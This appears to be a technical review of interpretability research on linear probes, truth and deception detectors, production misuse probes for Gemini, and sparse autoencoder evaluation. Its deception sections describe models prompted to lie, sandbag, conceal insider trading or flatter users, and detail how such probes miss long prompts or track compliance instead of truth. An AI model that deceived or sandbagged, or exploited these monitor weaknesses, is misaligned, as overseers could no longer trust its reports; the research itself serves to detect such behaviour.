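Neither selectivity nor code length shows that the network uses the information a probe reads. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* trained two models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One trained only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help it with the task, and the other trained on the same amount of ordinary data. A probe read tense with 82.79% accuracy from the first model and 82.93% from the second.

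Much of this information came from the models' initial, ready-made word vectors. When the models started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to around 60%, which is still better than guessing. Probes can also detect pure noise. In a synthetic test, a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. A probe identified which strings contained the inserted letter with accuracy well above chance.

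A property that a probe can read may also account for very little of the variation in a network's activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) tests this by predicting activations from the property, the reverse of the usual probe. In a speech model trained to recognise speakers, a probe could read phonetic features from the top layers, but those features accounted for a negligible share of the variation in those layers' activations.

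### Removing the property

If a network uses a property, removing it should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Their procedure was:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation. For one direction w of length 1, this gives h′ = h − (w·h)w.
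3. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no probe beats always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the network continue from the altered activations, and measure its accuracy at predicting words.

Any large change to the activations can hurt a network, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal. These are some of their results, in per cent:

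| Property | Probe's accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Grammatical role | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |

The probe usually identified where a phrase began, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removal, although six is a small sample. Removing part-of-speech information caused the kind of errors one would expect. When BERT predicted hidden words, its predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

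The last row is much less informative because BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 of them severely damages its accuracy. As a second control for this problem, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct labels back and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.78% for grammatical role, so in that case the procedure had also destroyed other information.

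Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment on three of the properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, calculated from the average activations, and LEACE provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the property. Removing part of speech reduced word accuracy from 94.12% to 86.87% with mean projection and to 90.18% with LEACE, while removing random directions made almost no difference. So BERT does use part of speech to predict words, but most of the original 32-point drop probably came from damage to other information.

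If removing a property doesn't hurt the network's performance, that result is also hard to interpret. These methods remove only what a linear probe can detect, and the network may rebuild the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

Removing a probe's directions can also fail to reveal that a network uses them. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply each bracket was nested, but removing the probes' directions had almost no effect. Blocking attention to the one bracket that needed closing reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking attention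 to a random token. But when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the attention scores, which determine how strongly the model attends to each token, they found that the same directions helped direct attention to the right bracket.

### Reading directions and steering directions

A researcher can also steer the network by pushing its activations along the probe's direction w, replacing h with h + αw. If the behaviour changes as the probe predicts, and a random push that disturbs the network equally does not have the same effect, this strengthens the case that the network uses the information the probe detects. Even then, the push may work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. If steering fails, the probe's direction may be the wrong one to push along.

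Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that contain the same random noise, and a concept raises the first number by 1. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise, so the best probe for the concept points along (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first number, so the average activation with the concept minus the average without it is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction therefore also changes the second number, which the concept does not affect.

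In general, write Δμ for this difference between the averages and Σ for the matrix that records how activations vary together within each class. Under standard assumptions, the best probe points along Σ⁻¹Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions,

w proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

which move from the probe towards Δμ as λ increases. They tested them in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted each push so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

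The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while Δμ reached only 0.60 to 0.89. But the best probe's direction was only 21% to 64% as effective as Δμ at steering the models towards true answers. Across two concepts and ten layers in each model, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 cases. How much worse the probe's direction steers depends on the concept, since for sentiment it steered about as well as Δμ. These probes were computed from the formula rather than trained with logistic regression, so a trained probe might behave somewhat differently.

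Wu and colleagues scored detection and steering separately and found that Δμ was among the best methods for detecting concepts in Gemma 2. This seems to conflict with its poor AUROC in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues used only 144 training examples per concept, too few to estimate how thousands of dimensions vary together.

Other recent results also show that information can be read from a model along directions that give little control over its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that directions for a term's parent category could often be used to read that category from Qwen3 14B reasonably accurately, but had little influence on the model's word predictions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction to steer a model towards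 correct answers, including using a probe's own weights. None consistently increased the number of correct answers, though the tests were small.

A probe's direction can also combine information that the network uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and used an SAE to split up the direction of a truth probe. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating these shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number ablated. Some effect was expected, because the researchers had selected these features partly for their influence on the answer. The more informative result is that ablating features aligned only with the probe flipped just 6% of the answers, although it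 changed the probe's reading far more. Ablating random features flipped 1%.

A feature can also affect a behaviour without being necessary for it. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) ablated fifteen features in GPT-2 small that tracked particular names. This weakened the model's preference for the correct name, but the model still chose it on 98% of prompts.

### What each kind of result supports

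The choice between "a" and "an" depends on whether the next word starts with a vowel sound. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained probes on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to recognise words that start with a vowel sound. The probes were over 99.8% accurate on held-out data in cross-validation.

By itself, a score like this shows only that someone with labelled examples can recover the property, or something correlated with it, from inputs like those tested. Kim and Lee trained and cross-validated the probes only on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", so a probe that tracked only the first letter would have scored 100%.

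A score above a control rules out the explanation the control was built to test. Random labels would have shown how much the probe could memorise, but a probe that tracked spelling could still have been highly selective. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to show that a representation "genuinely encodes" the target property. Kim and Lee used a better control by also testing the probes on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", where the first letter suggests the wrong article. The probes classified 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 correctly, so they were not relying on the first letter.

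A specific causal effect is evidence that a network uses the information a probe finds. Kim and Lee made up 500 word vectors and varied only the component along the probe's direction. When the models translated a sentence containing one of these invented words, their preference moved from "a" to "an" as the component increased. Steering along a matching direction at the point where the models choose the article flipped 84% to 90% of the choices at the best layers.

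This evidence covers only the behaviour Kim and Lee tested. When they asked the models directly whether an invented word began with a vowel sound, changing the same component had little consistent effect. They took their labels from whether *a* or *an* preceded each word in Wikipedia, so the direction may represent "takes *an*" rather than "starts with a vowel sound".

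## Whether probes still work on new kinds of input

Kim and Lee's probes still worked on exceptions such as "hour", which were a mild distribution shift. In practice the shift is usually larger. Someone building a lie detector has to train it on statements they know to be true or false, then use it on statements they can't check, often in another format. Researchers have tested probes for truth and deception under many such shifts, with mixed results.

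### Truth probes and negation

An early study found that probes trained to detect truth can fail on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using activations from LLaMA 30B. They trained on six topics and tested on another. The probes were right about 82% of the time on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to between 53% and 60%.

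Accuracy below 50% suggests the probes had found a property that agrees with truth in plain statements and opposes it in negated ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found such a property in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a linear probe at every layer on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both kinds.

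The early layers probably encode the association between Paris and France before the model processes "not". Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one about 10%. By layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the stable direction explained more. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) had already separated these two directions at layer 12, and its classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Poulis and colleagues think this two-direction account describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

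Reading too early a layer can't explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to the model instead. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. That fits the idea that more capable models represent truth more consistently, although Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer.

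Probes trained on simpler statements still work poorly on harder ones. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country. It scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before statements about simple facts also changed the truth direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

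### One truth direction or many

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to tell whether Qwen 2.5 7B had answered a question correctly. Their seven datasets covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between some of the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere.

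They attribute this to the angles between the probes. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Calling the probes "orthogonal" overstates this, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this 3,584-dimensional space would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Their other evidence is stronger. When they forced the probes to use few dimensions, most pairs shared fewer than 15% of them. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh. Even the best weighted sum of the six separate probes did worse than the probe trained on the seventh.

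Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that a failure to transfer doesn't rule out a general truth direction, because training on one domain may simply not find it. They propose that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work everywhere to some that work in only one domain. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie:

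- In sycophantic lies, the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.
- In expectation-inverted lies, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie.

A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

These results are more compatible than the titles suggest. Both groups found that probes trained on one domain often fail on another. Both also found that a probe trained on all the domains does about as well as the specialised ones, though it did slightly worse in Azizian and colleagues' tests. They disagree about whether this joint probe detects a general representation of truth.

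A joint probe can work on several domains even if the model has no common marker for truth. Suppose a model marks true statements about geography with the first number in its activation and true sums with the second, and leaves the other number at zero. A geography probe pointing along (1, 0) performs at chance on sums. A joint probe pointing along (1, 1) classifies both domains perfectly, but it would perform at chance on a third domain that used a third number. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their separately trained probes worked about as well as joint training, as we would expect if the model marked truth separately in each domain. Ying and colleagues' joint probe also can't be detecting literal truth alone, because it works on a domain where true statements count as lies.

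They acknowledge the possibility. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along their general direction slightly lowered its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while steering along most of the domain-specific directions raised it. One explanation they offer is that the general directions are sums of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes.

The transfer among the five kinds of statement is better evidence for something shared, since each probe was trained on only one kind. But all five kinds consist of short statements, and one language model wrote four of the five sets. The most relevant test for new kinds of lie is to leave a domain out of the training data, and Azizian and colleagues' probes did badly on it. Ying and colleagues also warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new types of deception.

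Some of the conflict may come from the labels. Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's own answers as right or wrong, and when a model doesn't know the answer, its activations may contain no sign that it made a mistake. The other studies mostly used statements that the models probably knew about.

Ying and colleagues also report that they can predict transfer almost perfectly from the geometry of two probes. If w_A is the probe from the training domain, w_B the probe from the test domain, and Σ the covariance matrix of the test activations, their measure is

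similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B).

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If w_B ranks the test examples almost perfectly, a probe whose scores correlate with it will obviously do well too. The measure also requires a probe trained on the test domain, so researchers can use it to explain a failure but not to predict one before they have labelled examples.

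### Deception probes

A deception probe should detect an intention to mislead, so training it only on true and false statements isn't enough. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) told a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and supplied the same factual statement as its response in both cases. They trained a logistic regression on the activations at each token of the statement to tell which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not simply learn whether the finished statement was true.

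Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this design achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). They add that it sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and that follow-up work found it often flagged fiction and role-play.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used another of the original team's datasets, in which the model plays a character with an opportunity to lie. They trained a probe on these role-plays in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. In "Report", a trader decides whether to admit using inside information. In "Confirm", a trader who has already hidden this is asked about it directly. The third dataset is sandbagging. The AUROCs were:

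| Test data | Trained on role-play | Trained on the test domain | Role-play, components chosen with test labels | Role-play, components chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, Report | 0.706 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Insider trading, Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 | – | – |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

Each score in the third column is cross-validated on a single dataset. Yoo and Skapars don't label these three scores, so the table assumes they follow the order in which the datasets are listed elsewhere in the paper. Even if the two insider-trading scores are swapped, the activations contained enough information for a probe to do much better than the role-play probe did on Report and sandbagging.

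They then looked for a better direction without retraining on the new data. Their method uses principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It works as follows:

1. Find the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations.
2. Starting with none, add the component that most improves the AUROC on labelled examples from the new domain. The probe's weights still come only from the role-play data.
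3. Stop when no component improves the AUROC by more than 0.001.
4. Test the probe on other examples from the new domain.

On average, 8 to 15 components were enough to produce the scores in the table's fourth column. So a probe trained on the role-play data can work well without the components that mislead it. Choosing the components with the greatest variance, or those with the most weight in the role-play probe, didn't work nearly as well on the two harder datasets.

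Step 2 needs labels from the new domain, which someone facing an unfamiliar kind of deception won't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore showed GPT-5-mini the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs. On Report, using these components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the one chosen with labels, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%.

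These results come from one model and one training dataset, and the researchers didn't compare the 19 components with random sets of 19. The language model's ratings also sometimes disagree with the label-based search. The language model rated a component that contrasts talk of medical leave with project updates only 3 out of 10, but the search had picked it for two of the three datasets. The component may be useful despite its low rating, or the search may have picked it because of a quirk in the data. Nobody has tested this by intervening on the components.

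### Deception takes several forms

Natarajan and colleagues think the search for one general deception probe is a mistake. They wrote 57 new pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for the Goldowsky-Dill design. Of these, 23 came from a taxonomy that includes bluffing, evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, plus some non-deceptive controls. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets in Gemma 2 9B.

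| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best taxonomy probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on a dataset in which the model is pressured to contradict facts it has learned. The score rose from 0.374 with the original instructions to 0.697 with instructions about dishonesty under pressure. In a separate analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer and the choice of training facts each explained less than 3%.

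The 0.797 score is somewhat inflated because they picked the best of many probes using the same data they scored it on. They describe it as a ceiling, and say tests on synthetic data suggest that someone who knows the type of deception in advance can get close to it. I would put more weight on the small gain from the best single probe, because they chose that probe using separate examples.

Changing the training facts made little difference, and they also conclude from this that the probes detect deceptive intent. That doesn't follow, because the honest and dishonest training examples differ only in the instruction, and a probe could do equally well by detecting some other effect of the instruction.

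von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for such effects. They had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and compared the characters' answers with the truthful answers of the ordinary assistant. A probe could separate these just by noticing which character the system prompt described. They therefore also placed both answers after the same character's prompt.

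In another test, the question was of the form "What is 7 + 6?", with an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so that the false answer was always the one that complied with the instruction. Here are the AUROCs for truth in Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and a new one:

| What the probe trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Wrong answer complies |
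|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

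In the last column, probes that had looked like good lie detectors ranked the wrong answer as more truthful when it followed the formatting instruction. In most of their training data, the honest answer was probably also the compliant one. The new probe's training data include questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, so the honest answer is not always the compliant one.

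### Short prompts and long ones

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they trained the probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly using short prompts. On very long prompts, a standard linear probe missed 99.13% of these requests.

The probe scores every token and averages the scores. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each and every other token scores −1, a 120-token prompt averages about 8. A 900,000-token prompt averages about −0.999, almost the same as it would without the request. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the weights must add up to 1, so a huge number of irrelevant tokens can outweigh a few important ones. The attention probe missed 87.88%.

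Kramár and colleagues tried two ways around this. MultiMax takes the highest token score instead of an average. It does so for several scoring directions v_h and adds the results:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j),

where y_j is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it. The other design slides a window of 10 tokens along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest. Both trained only on the shorter prompts.

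| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Sliding windows (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

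Taking a maximum can cause false alarms on long prompts, because a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to produce one high score by accident. Kramár and colleagues had set the alarm threshold using short prompts, and one version of MultiMax raised false alarms on 82.14% of the long ordinary prompts. Averaging over a small window reduces the effect of a single stray token.

The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare, so a probe that misses nearly every long attack still has an error of only 6.18%. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe takes far less compute to run than a language model. Combining the two, with Gemini 2.5 Flash checking only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, worked better than using either alone. Google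 has since deployed probes based on this work.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A probe may fail on new inputs because the signal is absent from the activations, because the probe learned a spurious direction, or because the label means something else in the new setting. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to know which one applies.

The first thing to try is a new probe trained on labelled examples from the new setting. If that fails too, that layer and token probably don't carry the signal in a form a linear probe can read, and more training data from the old setting won't help. Poulis and colleagues found such a failure with sums involving three operations. With one wording of the prompt, even a probe trained on these sums reached only 0.59.

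Yoo and Skapars' new probes succeeded, so something in the activations tracks the labels, though it may not be deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes separately on each of their ten datasets and got an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them. Scores that high might partly reflect quirks that distinguish the honest examples from the deceptive ones in each dataset.

Retraining also can't distinguish a spurious direction from a change in the label's meaning, because the new probe will fit the new labels in either case. To tell them apart, researchers need to score the old probe against each candidate property on examples where those properties differ. Von Klinski and colleagues did this with their bracket test, in which truth and compliance are exact opposites, so an AUROC of 0.032 for truth is an AUROC of 0.968 for compliance. They then removed the link between truth and compliance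 from the training data, and the resulting probe also did better on the role-playing characters. This improvement is the best evidence here that a spurious direction caused at least some of the failures.

That explanation is incomplete. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the bracket test and on two similar tests for other shortcuts, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so some other property must be causing the low score.

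Sometimes a working probe appears to fail on new inputs because the label has changed. When a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, the statement is false, but the model is doing what the user asked and may not be deceiving anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as anything that contradicts the default assistant's beliefs, because the false content can harm users either way. A probe that doesn't flag the statement has failed by that definition, but may be right by one based on intent. Models can also deceive without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models can reliably do this with misleading statements, which even a perfect truth probe would miss. People therefore have to decide which property they want a probe to track, since experiments can only show which one it does track.

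The Gemini probes had trouble with long prompts for a different reason. The signal was present and the probe's direction still worked, but averaging the token scores diluted the signal. Kramár and colleagues' results support this explanation. They trained a linear probe in the usual way and changed only how it combined the token scores. Taking the highest value of a running average cut the share of long attacks it missed from 99.13% to 1.73%, though the false alarm rate on long ordinary prompts rose to 13.55%.

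Many reported failures still lack such a diagnosis. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four lie detectors on 31 models that had been prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. But the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on models that the researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs. Any of the causes above could produce that drop.

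Successful transfer also needs checking. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history in a small Qwen model. The paper notes that the lies shared a template, which the probe may have learned instead of deception. Levinstein and Herrmann argue more generally that researchers can only train and test probes on statements they can label with confidence. Among these statements, the true ones are almost the same as the commonly believed ones, and as the ones that are easy to verify online, so a probe that had learned either of these properties instead of truth would still get excellent scores.

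## Whether sparse autoencoders find the network's own features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from a network's activations, without the labelled examples a probe needs. People then work out what each direction represents. If these directions were the ones the network computes with, researchers could list everything the network represents, including properties nobody had thought to look for.

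### How an SAE works

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. This is possible if only a few features are active at once. Suppose an activation has two dimensions, and three features point along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero correctly leaves only the first feature. But if all three features are equally active, they add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

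In general, the hypothesis says that an activation x is a sum Σ aⱼfⱼ, where there are far more directions fⱼ than dimensions and nearly all the strengths aⱼ are zero. An SAE tries to recover the strengths and directions in two steps:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. In the original design, training minimises

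loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|,

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. Newer designs control the number of active features more directly:

- TopK keeps the k highest encoder scores for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch, so complicated inputs can use more.
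- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets any score below it to zero.
- Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that general features survive alongside specific ones.

### Labels and their scores

A dictionary can have over 100,000 features, too many for people to label by hand. Most researchers use some version of a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for labelling individual neurons:

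1. Show GPT-4 passages on which the neuron is highly active, with its activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
2. Give a language model only the description, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some passages.
3. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

SAE researchers often use scores that take less compute. In detection scoring, a model uses the label to pick out the passages on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it classifies whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

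Labels that score well can still be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 labels from Bills and colleagues' method that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons were active on only 64% of the test phrases that their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the text that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Labels with higher scores were no more accurate, although all 300 scores fell in a narrow range.

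Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten passages, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random, so the mistake affects the score only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%. Detection scoring has the same weakness when it draws its inactive passages at random.

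They also replaced neurons' activations with values from other inputs and found no evidence that the neurons had the causal roles their labels implied. This may be because single neurons are the wrong unit to study, which is the usual argument for SAEs. But the labels of SAE features depend on the same kind of scoring.

### Recovering planted features

A more direct way to test an SAE is to train it on artificial activations whose features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave every SAE the correct settings, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time.

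When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, yet they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the BatchTopK dictionary.

They then made the feature frequencies long-tailed, as they are in practice. The most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7% to 9%. So explained variance didn't show how many of the true features an SAE had recovered.

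The low counts are a little less serious because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times any feature is active. But someone looking for signs of deception or sabotage may well be interested in the rare features.

Real features also tend to occur together, while these were independent. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered them best.

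### Dictionaries that are partly random

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers compare SAEs using benchmarks. Korznikov and colleagues tested the benchmarks by preventing part of the SAE from learning and checking whether its scores fell. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which have 2,304 numbers. Some SAEs trained normally, and others had one of three restrictions:

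- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active, stay random. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The evaluation used three benchmarks besides explained variance. The label score measures how accurately GPT-4o mini, given only a feature's label, separates 50 passages that activate the feature from 50 that don't. Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing swaps feature strengths between inputs to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Its score averages how often the target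 fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. Guessing also gets 0.5 on the other two benchmarks.

The results for BatchTopK were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Label score | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
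| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim is that the restricted SAEs match trained ones on labels (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single restricted SAE came that close on all three. The probing score comes from the SAE with the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the one with the soft-frozen decoder. The frozen decoder's editing score was only slightly better than doing nothing. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing, 20 of 30 on causal editing and all 30 on explained variance.

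The restricted SAEs are also only partly random. A soft-frozen direction can move a long way towards a true feature, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point. The soft-frozen SAE's encoder can also learn when each feature should be active, which is what a label describes. That probably explains why its labels scored so much better than the frozen-encoder SAE's.

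However, when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the sparse probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

This null test shows that good scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's features, since an SAE can score nearly as well with directions it mostly didn't learn. The trained SAE's features may still be real, and the restricted SAEs may get similar scores for other reasons. For example, among 73,728 features, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

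### SAEs on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the SAE, a method Adebayo and colleagues had used to test saliency maps. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of a similar size, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the labels' fuzzing scores were about as good for the random network as for the trained one.

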